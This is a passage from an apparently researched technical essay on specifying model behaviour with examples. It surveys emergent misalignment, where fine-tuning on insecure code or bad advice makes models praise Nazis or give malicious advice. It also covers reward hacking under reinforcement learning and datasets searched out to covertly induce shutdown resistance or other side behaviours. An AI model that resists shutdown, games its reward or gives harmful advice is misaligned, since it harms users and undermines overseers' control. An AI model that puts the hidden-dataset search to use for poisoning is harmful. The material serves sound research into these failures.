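With a single demonstration, order no longer matters, but the label biases become harder to avoid. The demonstration's label is both the most common and the most recent, with no second label to balance it, so both biases push the model towards repeating it.

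Inferring a rule from a single demonstration may also be harder. *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, nearly all of a rule's effect on the model's decision came through the positions of the demonstrations, mainly their labels. The paper concludes that the model derives the rule from relations across demonstrations. With only one demonstration there are no such relations, so the model would depend more on recognizing a familiar task.

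There is little direct evidence about what a model learns from a single demonstration. Si and colleagues always used 16 demonstrations, so their experiments don't show how strong the preferences are with only one. In Wang and colleagues' study, one solved problem in the prompt greatly improved the mathematics scores of Qwen's 7B model. However, the task was already clear, so the model didn't have to choose between several plausible ones.

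Liu and colleagues tested no fewer than two demonstrations, so their study doesn't directly show whether one is enough. With two demonstrations of bad financial advice, 40.6 per cent of Gemini's coherent replies were misaligned, about the same as the 39.7 per cent with eight. The rate fell to 7.8 per cent with 64 demonstrations, and Gemini refused more often as the prompts grew longer. The similar rates with two and eight suggest that one might be enough, but with demonstrations of false beliefs the rate rose from 3.3 per cent with two to 16.1 per cent with four, which suggests that it might not. Each series used only one set of examples, so the content of the added examples may have mattered as much as their number.

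Tong and colleagues' formula implies that the instruction has the most influence when there are few demonstrations. A description can sometimes replace the demonstrations altogether. When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini a description of a misaligned persona and no examples, 68.8 per cent of its replies were misaligned. In the same experiment, eight demonstrations of bad financial advice led to misaligned replies 41.4 per cent of the time.

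## Thousands of narrow examples with broad effects

If a developer's example fits too many rules, adding more of the same kind may not help, because a thousand exchanges about wine would still fit a rule about wine. Emergent misalignment is a large-scale test of this. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning on about 6,000 examples, all of the same kind. Steering vectors built from single examples can also produce it, as can a few demonstrations in a prompt.

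### Six thousand pieces of insecure code

Each example paired a request for Python code with a reply that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on these examples and then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to programming. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the trained model gave answers such as malicious advice or praise for Nazis about 20 per cent of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o never did.

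The 20 per cent rate comes from eight questions that the researchers picked because they produced interesting behaviour. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how often the model misbehaved in general.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls from the original study. Training on secure code did not cause broad misalignment, so the cause isn't training on code in general. Neither did training on insecure code presented as educational material. The model seems to have learned from what the code implied about the assistant. A helpful assistant might write insecure code for a lesson, but only a careless or malicious one would put it in someone's program without telling them.

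All 6,000 examples also fit a narrow rule, "write insecure code when someone asks for code". Even this much repetition did not confine the behaviour to code, and more examples made it broader. The Decoder reports that models trained on 500 distinct examples showed little misalignment, while those trained on 6,000 showed a lot. The subject of the examples still had some effect, because the models misbehaved more when they had to answer in the format of code.

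### Why the broad rule wins

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* compares the two solutions directly. Besides the common direction for general misalignment, the researchers found one for the narrow behaviour, but they had to add a penalty to the loss to make the model learn it. In outline, such a loss looks like this:

L(θ) = −log p(y | x; θ) + λ · KL( p(· | x′; θ) ‖ p(· | x′; θ₀) )

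The first term is the usual training loss for a harmful reply y to a request x on the training subject. The second uses KL divergence to compare the new model, θ, with the original, θ₀, on some other request x′. KL divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time and the new one 20 per cent. If the only outcomes are harmful and harmless, the divergence is about 0.43. The number λ sets how heavily the loss penalises such a change.

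The general solution achieves a lower loss, and perturbing it does less damage. It also has more influence on the model's predictions for text like that used in pre-training. This suggests that the model already used something like a distinction between good and bad characters, and that fine-tuning only had to shift it.

A small advantage in loss could also explain why more examples made the behaviour broader. Suppose the general rule makes each training reply 0.1 per cent more likely than the narrow rule does. After 500 examples, the odds in favour of the general rule have grown by a factor of 1.001⁵⁰⁰, or about 1.6. After 6,000, they have grown by a factor of about 400. Fine-tuning isn't exact Bayesian updating and the 0.1 per cent is invented, but the arithmetic shows how examples that hardly distinguish two rules can still add up to a strong preference for the wrong one.

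Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrow solution without using a penalty. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the learning rate rose and fell so that some runs might settle on a different solution. They wanted to find a run that matched or beat another on training loss and was clearly better aligned. The differences they found were small, and shrank as they sampled more answers. In most of their experiments across models and datasets, misalignment rose as training loss fell.

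The penalty succeeds because the harmful examples don't show how the model should behave everywhere else, and the penalty does. However, *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of several defences of this type, none of which fully preserved the narrow behaviour while preventing the broad one.

A similar penalty did very well on a related problem, the spread of a trained behaviour to other system prompts. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this spread in models trained with a fixed system prompt in front of every example. Models trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" also did so under many other prompts, whereas some other training prompts kept the behaviour largely confined. Across 120 fine-tuned models, behaviours were more confined to the training prompt when its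 activations differed more from the model's default ones (correlation 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B).

Zhao and colleagues then penalized changes to the default behaviour during reinforcement learning. Reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, fell from 42–55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. A feature shared by all the examples can therefore limit where a behaviour appears, but only if the model treats that feature as a departure from its normal role.

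### Which examples do the damage

Paulo and colleagues asked whether all harmful examples contribute equally. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice and asked it 44 questions, some about its views and others about everyday problems and emergencies. About 45 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with fewer than 5 per cent before fine-tuning.

They then gave each training example an influence score. In the simpler of their two main versions, the score is the cosine similarity between the example's gradient and a gradient that makes misaligned answers more likely and aligned ones less likely. The same overlap determines how a small training step on one text affects another. To check the scores, they retrained the model on different parts of the data, 12 times for each part.

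| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining (%, approximate) |
|---|---|
| None | 45 |
| A random 20 per cent | 45 |
| The most influential 20 per cent | 40 |
| The least influential 20 per cent | 55 |

The choice of examples mattered more when only a few were kept. After training on one selection of 5 per cent, or about 300 examples, up to 60 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with only 20 per cent for a different 5 per cent. Training on a random 5 per cent produced as much misalignment as the full dataset, or slightly more.

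A single pass over 59 examples, one per cent of the dataset, had little effect. But when Paulo and colleagues repeated the examples to reach the usual number of updates, the 59 most influential reproduced most of the misalignment, while the 59 least influential caused barely any. The number of examples therefore means little without knowing which examples they are and how often the model trains on them.

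These numbers are much lower than those for insecure code, where 500 distinct examples had little effect. The models differ, but so does how closely the test questions resemble the training examples. Many of the 44 questions ask for advice, which the model had learned to give badly, while none of the training examples for GPT-4o resembled a question about ruling the world.

Influential examples are hard to identify by reading them. They tended to be overconfident and clearly wrong, but selecting examples for those qualities worked less well than using the scores. The scores also varied between models. For advice about cars, correlations between different models' scores were mostly 0.3 to 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for repeated runs of one model. For advice about careers and education, some of the correlations between models were negative.

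Models learn the narrow task better from some examples than from others. A model trained on the least influential fifth of the examples gave bad career advice slightly less than 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 95 per cent for a model trained on the full dataset. This may partly explain why some examples cause less misalignment.

### A line that links narrow and broad behaviour

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, separate how much a model learns from how far it spreads. They trained five models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports. They varied the learning rate, the length of training and other settings, and measured how often each model gave unsafe advice on the training subject and on others, such as home repairs. The two rates followed the relationship

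Φ⁻¹(rate on another subject) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, stretches out rates near zero and 100 per cent. It turns 50 per cent into 0, 84 per cent into about 1 and 98 per cent into about 2. For each pair of subjects, models from different families, trained with different settings, fell close to the same line. For medicine and home repairs, the line accounted for 97 per cent of the variation.

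The table shows what such lines imply, using an invented α of −0.5 and two values of the slope β.

| Unsafe on the training subject (%) | Unsafe on the other subject, β = 0.6 (%) | Unsafe on the other subject, β = 0.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 16 |
| 50 | 31 | 31 |
| 90 | 61 | 51 |
| 99 | 81 | 67 |

Moving along a line reduces the spread only by making the model learn less. To get the same behaviour with less spread, a developer needs a different line. A line with a lower slope helps only once the model has learned the behaviour well.

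Most training choices didn't change the line much. On Qwen2.5-14B, varying LoRA's rank or the strength of weight decay, which discourages large weights, changed the slope by at most 0.13. Models trained on 2,048 to 6,144 examples also stayed close to a line for every pair of subjects tested. More examples of the same kind therefore move a model along the line without narrowing the behaviour.

Training only the last three layers did lower the slope. In all ten pairs of subjects, it was lower than when training only the first three, and for Qwen2.5-14B it was typically 0.28 lower than when training the whole model. Mukherjee and colleagues don't know why. The effect may be specific to some behaviours. When they trained models to be sycophantic (to agree with users too readily), the behaviour spread almost completely to other subjects whichever layers they trained.

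They also tested whether lines fitted to four models could predict the fifth. For sycophancy, the predictions explained a median of 94 per cent of the variation. For unsafe advice, the median was 67 per cent, and in seven of 50 tests the predictions were worse than guessing the average.

Bad medical advice and bad advice about wiring are much more alike than insecure code and praise for Nazis, so these lines may not extend to the stranger cases. The rates also depend on the criteria used to judge the answers. Of the same set of more than 500,000 answers about medicine and home repairs, 25.4 per cent were unsafe by the researchers' own criteria, but only 4.3 per cent were unsafe by the original study's criteria. The relationship between the two rates was similar under both sets of criteria.

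### Objections to emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on insecure code does not reliably misalign open models. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, where it worked, and on 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights. They had each model complete 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They compared models trained on insecure code with models trained on secure code to remove any effect of fine-tuning on code in general.

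Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became more misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one run. The effect could be severe. When completing a sentence about betrayal, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, but about hunting the person down and shooting them after training on insecure code.

The misalignment also tended to appear after a model had learned most of the insecure coding skill. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last copy that wasn't significantly more misaligned than its secure-code counterpart. On average, that copy had already learned 93 per cent of the skill. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it came at step 8 of 40, after about 1,000 of the 5,400 examples. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping before it became significant preserved at least 90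 per cent of the skill. They couldn't save copies of GPT-4o, but training it at a much lower learning rate removed 76.5 per cent of its misalignment and kept almost all of the skill.

They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. Their evidence is good for code and weak for advice. When they trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned early in training, and stopping in time always meant losing more than a tenth of what the model was meant to learn. Their test questions concern harm and safety, which are closer to medical advice than to code. Even with code, stopping early may hide some of the misalignment. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

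The line that Mukherjee and colleagues found could partly explain late misalignment. On the steeper line in the table, a rise from 93 to 99 per cent on the training subject raises the rate on the other subject from 65 to 81 per cent. The side behaviour is therefore still growing quickly when the training task looks finished.

Another objection is that the fine-tuned models aren't misaligned. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* reports asking a GPT-4o fine-tuned on the insecure code what it would do as ruler of the world. The model replied that it would make kindness and understanding mandatory, which the post describes as idealistic and not at all typical of GPT-4o. On this view, training removes a filter rather than giving the model bad aims. One answer can't settle the question. For a developer, though, a missing filter is still a side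 behaviour that the 6,000 code examples didn't rule out.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that superficial properties of the data can produce misleading results. Training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice misaligned it. They then trained it on safe advice, and about 40 examples were enough to reverse most of the effect. Surprisingly, the model stayed aligned when they trained it on risky advice again.

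However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the risky advice misaligned the model again. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is weaker than earlier work suggests. Their result counts mainly against claims about how quickly and permanently a model recovers, since they reproduced the original effect. The result comes from one model, but it illustrates how thousands of examples can share a spurious feature.

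Researchers have also relied too much on a single misalignment score. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. If a behaviour's rate is r before training and r′ afterwards, they report

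Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A behaviour that rises from 20 to 60 per cent has a Δ of 0.5, because it has covered half the distance to 100 per cent.

The eight models fine-tuned on insecure code scored an average of 0.00 on the original eight questions, which fits Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that insecure code rarely misaligns smaller open models. Yet the training raised discrimination by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the original questions, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The score on those questions had a correlation of 0.84 with the average change across all eight behaviours, so it is a reasonable measure of how much a model changed, but a poor guide to which behaviours changed.

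The models' susceptibility also varied widely, from an average Δ of 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Domingues and colleagues suggest that Qwen's figure may be low because their form of LoRA left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched. Ministral lost almost seven points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between susceptibility and size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible. The two results may be compatible, because the effect of insecure code was consistent only in models with more than 200 billion weights, and Domingues and colleagues tested none larger than 70 billion.

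These objections make it unreasonable to treat 20 per cent as a typical rate, to expect insecure code to misalign most models, or to describe misalignment as a single quantity. The central finding has still held up well. Narrowly harmful data, especially bad advice, can change a model's behaviour on other subjects, and Domingues and colleagues found almost no such change in models trained on the same prompts with good answers. But harmless-looking data isn't always a safe control. When Zhang and colleagues trained models on internet users' answers to chemistry questions, even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones.

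### Predicting side effects from the data

A developer has some reason to expect trouble from training a model on insecure code or reckless medical advice. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) looks for datasets without such warning signs. It mentions a real case in which a dataset of business skills, used by Anthropic to train Claude Opus 4.7, turned out to make the model less honest.

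They chose eight side behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. For each one, they searched for datasets of about 150 examples that produced the behaviour, looked like ordinary training data and didn't reveal their effect to a reader. One of their methods had a language model write descriptions of possible datasets, then generated the data, trained a small model on it and kept revising the most successful descriptions. Other methods rewrote or filtered existing data.

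The search produced 6,575 datasets. One consists of everyday questions and answers that have nothing to do with emotion, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated, distressed apologies. Ye and colleagues searched using a model with only 1.7 billion weights, but 72 per cent of the datasets had the same side effect on all five other models they tried. The effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. Because the datasets come from a deliberate search, their number doesn't show how common such effects are in ordinary data.

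To test whether experts could predict the side effects, Ye and colleagues showed 64 of the datasets to machine learning researchers, who had to pick the side effect from the list of eight. Many datasets caused several of the behaviours, and any of these counted as correct, so random guessing would be right half the time. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right in 63 per cent of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, was right in 86 per cent.

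This scoring makes everyone's predictions look better than they were. About 67 per cent of the datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so someone who gave that answer every time, without reading anything, would have done slightly better than the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol also usually gave that answer when it missed the behaviour a dataset was designed to produce. If only the intended behaviour counts as correct, the researchers were right in 21 per cent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 57 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

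The model's advantage is still large on the stricter measure, but its exact size depends on which datasets were tested. Ye and colleagues had graded each dataset's difficulty by how many of three GPT-5.6 models failed to identify the effect, and they deliberately included easy and hard ones. The hardest datasets for the models were also hard for people, who scored only five points above chance on them.

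Prediction may improve if it also uses the model the developer intends to train. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activations on test questions before any harmful fine-tuning. They used only these activations to predict 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in how well aligned its answers to those questions would be after the fine-tuning. This is far too little to certify a dataset as safe, but it could help a developer decide which out-of-scope questions to test first.

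## How many examples a behaviour specification needs

Thousands of narrow examples can have broad effects, so a longer specification isn't necessarily more precise. A new example helps only if it counts against a rule that fits the earlier examples. Simple calculations with the wine exchange show when ten examples are plenty and when no number would be enough.

### Removing accidental features

Suppose the target behaviour is asking shoppers about money, and the wine exchange has m features that are irrelevant to it, such as the wine, the dinner and the length of the reply. The developer writes more exchanges in which the assistant asks a shopper about money. Each new exchange keeps any given irrelevant feature with a probability of one half. The expected number of irrelevant features that all n exchanges share is then

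m × 2^(−(n−1))

With m = 20, the expected number of remaining features is 20 after one exchange, 10 after two, 1.25 after five and about 0.04 after ten. After ten exchanges, there is less than a 5 per cent chance that any of the 20 features remains. Ten is surprisingly few, given that 20 features that each may or may not matter allow more than a million different rules.

The number of features has little effect on how many exchanges are needed. Even with 20,000 features, 20 exchanges would be enough. The variety of the exchanges matters much more. If each new exchange had a 0.9 probability of keeping a given feature, removing the original 20 features would take 58 exchanges. If every exchange is about wine, that feature will always remain, however many exchanges are added.

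A developer who chooses examples deliberately can do better than chance. A second exchange with none of the 20 features, perhaps a long reply to someone buying a tent, rules out all of them at once.

This calculation shows only which rules fit the examples. A model may still follow a rule that the examples contradict, as GPT-3 did when it kept using the sentiment of reviews despite eight demonstrations to the contrary.

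### Where the behaviour should stop

Ten varied exchanges with shoppers still fit the rule "ask everyone about money". All ten are positive examples, meaning that each contains the target behaviour. Positive examples never show a case that the intended rule excludes, so they can limit how broadly the behaviour applies only if the developer chose them in a way that makes the missing cases informative.

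Random sampling from the rule's scope would do this. If the assistant were meant to ask everyone about money, a random sample of ten exchanges would hardly ever consist entirely of shoppers. For a rule that covers |h| cases, the probability of drawing n particular examples is

p(examples | h) = 1 / |h|ⁿ

Every example that fits both a narrow rule and a broad one is evidence for the narrow rule. Psychologists call this the size principle. Suppose one rule covers 10 cases and another covers 100, and the learner initially favours the broad rule by 1,000 to 1. Each example is ten times as likely under the narrow rule.

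| Examples | Odds, narrow rule to broad rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 to 100 |
| 2 | 1 to 10 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 |
| 4 | 10 to 1 |

The result depends entirely on how the examples were sampled. Suppose the developer copied the exchanges from a wine merchant's chat log. They would all involve shoppers, whether the developer wanted the behaviour with shoppers or with everyone. The examples are then equally likely under both rules, so the odds stay at 1 to 1,000 however many the developer copies.

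People seem to generalize in roughly this way. Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, found support for the principle across a variety of datasets. The evidence for language models is weaker. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, used a game in which a computer program produces numbers up to 100 and the player judges which other numbers it would produce. If the program produces 2, 16 and 4, the rule could be "powers of two", which covers seven numbers, or "even numbers", which covers 50. The size principle favours powers of two by (50/7)³, or about 364 to 1.

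Five models, including GPT-4o, showed no strong preference of this kind. Llama 3 8B answered "yes" to 85 per cent of the numbers it judged, compared with 24 per cent for people. When the prompt listed the properties of each number, GPT-4o's judgements came close to human ones, while the other models improved less consistently. GPT-4o could evidently recognise powers of two but didn't use the rule until the properties were listed. Newer models may be able to use it without the list.

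We have even less reason to expect fine-tuning to follow the size principle. Its usual loss, −log p(y | x; θ), measures only how likely the reply y is given the request x. "Ask shoppers" and "ask everyone" make the same replies to shoppers equally likely, so the loss doesn't distinguish them, however the developer sampled the requests. A steering vector doesn't follow the principle either, because the developer applies it on every request, whatever examples it came from.

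### One sentence of feedback

A developer can also describe the scope in words and have a model write the examples. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in *RLVF* (reinforcement learning from verbal feedback), using single sentences of feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss."

Another of their sentences asks for nothing but code in answer to Python questions. From a sentence like this, GPT-4 first listed categories of related requests. It then wrote two kinds of prompt for each category:

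- In-scope prompts, such as a request to write a queue in Python.
- Near-scope prompts, which look similar but shouldn't be affected, such as a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing.

The researchers added unrelated out-of-scope prompts from an existing dataset, such as a question about when the Haitian revolution began. The model they wanted to change answered all the prompts, then revised its in-scope answers to follow the feedback. They trained it with the loss

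L = L_prefer(in scope) + λ₁ L_keep(out of scope) + λ₂ L_keep(near scope)

The first term trains the model to prefer the revised answer to the original one. The other two train it to keep giving its original answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their weights. Each piece of feedback was a single sentence, but with 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope prompts, its specification included well over a thousand examples of what should stay the same.

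Stephan and colleagues tested the method, called C3PO, on 100 pieces of feedback, half written by themselves and half by GPT-4. The model was Mistral 7B. Simple rules or GPT-4 scored each new answer from −1 to 1, depending on whether it followed the feedback less or more than the original model's answer did. The in-scope score is the average. The out-of-scope score averages the absolute values, since any change there is unwanted, and it includes the near-scope prompts. The overall score is

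(in-scope score + 1 − out-of-scope score) / 2

| Method | In-scope change | Out-of-scope change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| The same, with reasoning first about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Fine-tuning on revised answers | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| The same, plus original answers to other prompts | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| Preference training on in-scope prompts only | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
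| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

An unchanged model would score about 0.5 overall. Putting the feedback in the prompt scored only slightly higher, even though the prompt told the model to apply the feedback only where relevant. Preference training on in-scope prompts alone scored lower than the unchanged model. The overall score gives both kinds of error equal weight, so a developer who cares more about in-scope behaviour might still choose the prompt.

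The last two rows are the most useful to compare because those methods used the same in-scope data. Adding prompts where nothing should change reduced the out-of-scope change from 0.517 to 0.150. It also raised the in-scope score, perhaps because training on ordinary answers kept the model's writing from deteriorating. A stricter constraint, which matched the original model's probabilities for every possible next word, made the model follow the feedback much less on in-scope prompts.

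GPT-4 wrote the in-scope and near-scope prompts for both training and testing, and the test prompts came from the same categories as the training prompts. The results therefore show how well the model learned the scope as GPT-4's prompts represent it. They are less informative about requests that GPT-4 wouldn't have written.

### Preferences applied in the wrong place

Later research has mostly studied the same problem in assistants that remember users' preferences. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help them sleep. The researchers gave models a stored preference and a request, and asked whether the preference should be ignored, taken into account or allowed to determine the answer. People correctly ignored irrelevant preferences 86 per cent of the time.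 Among the four models tested, the rate ranged from 6 per cent (Qwen2.5-7B) to 38 per cent (DeepSeek-V3), and GPT-5's was 12 per cent.

Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, found that newer models can usually tell where a preference applies, although those results suggest otherwise. When the models had to choose between "apply" and "suppress" on some of the same data, they correctly chose "suppress" for between 72 and 81 per cent of the irrelevant preferences that the prompt stated explicitly. On another benchmark, Gemma 4 31B did so for 99 per cent of the irrelevant preferences, but when it wrote answers to the same requests, a judge scored the presence of those preferences at 9.44 out of 10.

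Asking for a decision first and then an answer reduced the problem but made the decisions worse. Ministral 3 8B correctly suppressed 84 per cent of the irrelevant preferences on that benchmark when it only had to decide, and 19 per cent when it also had to answer. To find out why, Jang and colleagues measured a decision score,

s = log p(apply) − log p(suppress)

Just mentioning that an answer would follow raised this score for relevant and irrelevant preferences alike. Suppose a relevant preference scores 3 and an irrelevant one scores −2, and the mention adds 4 to both. The scores become 7 and 2, and the model applies both preferences because both scores are positive. The gap between the scores hasn't changed, so subtracting 4 from each would correct the mistake. The researchers estimated one such constant on separate data, and subtracting it reduced the unwanted use of preferences while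 mostly keeping the wanted use.

More examples would not necessarily stop a behaviour from spreading too far, because the models could already distinguish cases where it applies from cases where it doesn't. A developer who sees this problem should first ask the model directly whether the behaviour applies. If the model answers correctly, the specification may already be clear enough.

### What contrasting examples add

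When the scope is unclear, the most efficient remedy is to add an example in which the behaviour doesn't appear. If the broad rule that the learner favoured by 1,000 to 1 is "ask everyone about money", the developer can add a question about why the sky is blue, with an ordinary answer. With an expected error rate of one in a hundred, as in the example about Sydney, this multiplies the odds for the narrow rule by 99. Two such examples bring the odds to almost 10 to 1 in favour of the narrow rule, a lead that took four positive examples to reach.

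Contrasting examples also don't depend on how the developer sampled the requests. Their evidence is in the reply, so it affects the fine-tuning loss.

The question about the sky doesn't rule out the wine rule, though. That takes a closer case, such as the opened bottle. Close cases help some models more than others. When Lu and colleagues added harmless look-alikes to the refusal training, Llama 3's result on OR-Bench didn't change, but the share of the benchmark's harmless requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered rose from 34 to 53 per cent. The look-alikes worked more reliably in a separate stage before the refusal training, which raised that share to 71 per cent. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share fell from 72 to 69 per cent when the look-alikes were simply added, but rose to 83 per cent with the separate stage.

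Contrast can also affect how well a model uses demonstrations. *Contrast Matters* (Malu, Malu et al., 2026) fine-tuned four open models on tasks such as translation, with worked examples in each training prompt. Models trained with randomly chosen examples gradually stopped using them and gained little even from a close match. Models trained with only the most similar examples copied more and did worse on inputs without a close match. Training on a mixture of prompts worked well with or without a close match. Some prompts had only random examples, some had only similar ones, and some had one similar example among random ones, so the model had to learn which examples were relevant.

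Contrasting data also carries a risk. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that when harmful data has little effect on its own, adding clean, contrasting examples can produce a harmful effect that appears only under certain conditions.

### Why no single number works

In the calculations, the number of examples needed varies widely with how varied the examples are, which rule the model favours at the start, and whether any examples show where the behaviour stops. The number varies just as much across experiments. One refusal restored refusals in damaged models, and adding more helped little, whereas contrast vectors took about 100 pairs to stabilise.

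Ordinary tasks also differ widely in how many examples they need. In *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, Je and Raffel (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks with 50 to 5,000 examples each. The model improved on some tasks with only 50 examples, but hardly improved on others until it had many more. Accuracy before training didn't reliably predict which tasks the model would learn from few examples.

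They summarize each task by the area A under its learning curve, with both axes scaled from 0 to 1 and the number of examples on a logarithmic scale. They approximate the curve as

f(x) = x^((1−A)/A)

Here x is the position on the logarithmic scale up to 5,000 examples, and f is the share of the possible improvement. The model needs about 270 examples to reach 90 per cent of that improvement if A is 0.8, and about 2,100 if A is 0.5.

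The best predictor of A was how closely the gradients of different examples agreed, measured on 32 labelled examples that the model was unsure about (correlation 0.675). This fits the role of gradient overlap in the one-step formula. But Je and Raffel measured accuracy only on the task itself, so a task that needs few examples by their measure could still need many more to keep the behaviour within its scope.

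Some behaviours may be hard to specify with any number of examples. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model label texts by a criterion given in a prompt, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise. They gave a second model only the texts and labels and had it try to reconstruct the prompt. They then checked whether the reconstructed prompt produced the same labels on new texts.

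The study covered about 1,200 concepts. Models could already convey concepts that depend on local patterns, such as surprise endings. Projections from smaller to larger models suggested that others, such as "comic voice", would remain difficult. Many of these involved identity or awareness of social groups. Definitions and explanations helped most with the concepts that models could already convey, and adding examples did little for the rest. People agreed moderately or strongly on 76 per cent of the concepts that were hard for models, so a developer may have a clear behaviour in mind that a model can't infer from examples.

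### Writing a specification

Nobody can know in advance how many examples a specification needs, so a developer needs a procedure for deciding when to stop adding them. The procedure below draws on the calculations and experiments above, but no study has tested it as a whole.

1. Write down the target rule and as many rival rules as possible that fit the first example.
2. Choose new examples on which the target rule and its rivals call for different replies.
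3. Add out-of-scope cases, including some that closely resemble in-scope ones.
4. Before building the intervention, set aside tests of the scope and of possible side behaviours.
5. Add examples in batches, and stop when a new batch no longer changes the test results.

For the wine exchange, three additions would already rule out a good deal.

| Request | Desired reply | Rules it counts against |
|---|---|---|
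| Which bicycle should I buy? | Four sentences, with a question about the budget in the second | Use two sentences; end with a question; talk about wine |
| How long does an opened bottle of wine keep? | An ordinary answer | Ask everyone about money; ask whenever wine comes up |
| Which wine can I get for under £15? | A recommendation, with no question about the budget | Ask every shopper about money |

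The shopper in the last request has already named a price, so asking about money would be silly. The original target rule, to ask shoppers about money, therefore needs an exception. The developer may not have noticed the need for one, and could easily have missed it even with a hundred more exchanges like the first.

A language model can suggest rival rules and borderline cases, but the developer should check them. In an experiment reported in *The Counterexample Game* (2026), models proposed counterexamples to definitions. Only 36 per cent were valid when Claude Opus 4.5 worked alone, and 21 per cent when several models took turns. Valid counterexamples also became harder to find as the definitions improved, which is when a developer would need them most.

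For steering, the examples should be contrast pairs whose two replies differ only in the target behaviour. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) includes a prompt for generating such pairs, with instructions to keep both answers short, give them the same structure and vary as few words as possible. Out-of-scope examples are less useful for building a fixed vector, because the vector can't encode the condition "only for shoppers". The developer can use these examples to choose the steering strength, or to train a separate classifier that decides when to add the vector. The tests should use the same steering strength as the finished system.

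For fine-tuning, the developer should include the out-of-scope examples in the training data, paired with the original model's own answers, as in C3PO. Each time the developer adds data, they should test a model trained on the whole set, since a batch that seems harmless alone may have different effects when combined with the rest. It also helps to keep the number of weight updates fixed when comparing sets of different sizes, to rule out an effect of longer training.

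For prompting, the developer should state the rule in words first and then use demonstrations for whatever the words leave unclear. At least one demonstration should show an ordinary answer to an out-of-scope request. If the behaviour still spreads, Jang and colleagues' results suggest using a separate request to decide whether the rule applies, before asking the model to write an answer. The developer would then include the rule only when it applies.

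The held-out tests need more cases than the specification does, but each case takes less work to write because it doesn't need a model reply. If an unwanted behaviour never appears in 100 independent tests, its true rate could still be about 3 per cent. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 tests. If a language model grades the tests, someone should check a sample of the grades by hand. *PersEvalBench* (2026) compares five model judges with human annotators on 806 replies that used information about a user well or badly. The judges were unreliable, especially at noticing when a reply had failed to use relevant information. A judge with this weakness would miss in-scope failures, so an intervention that acts too rarely would look well contained.

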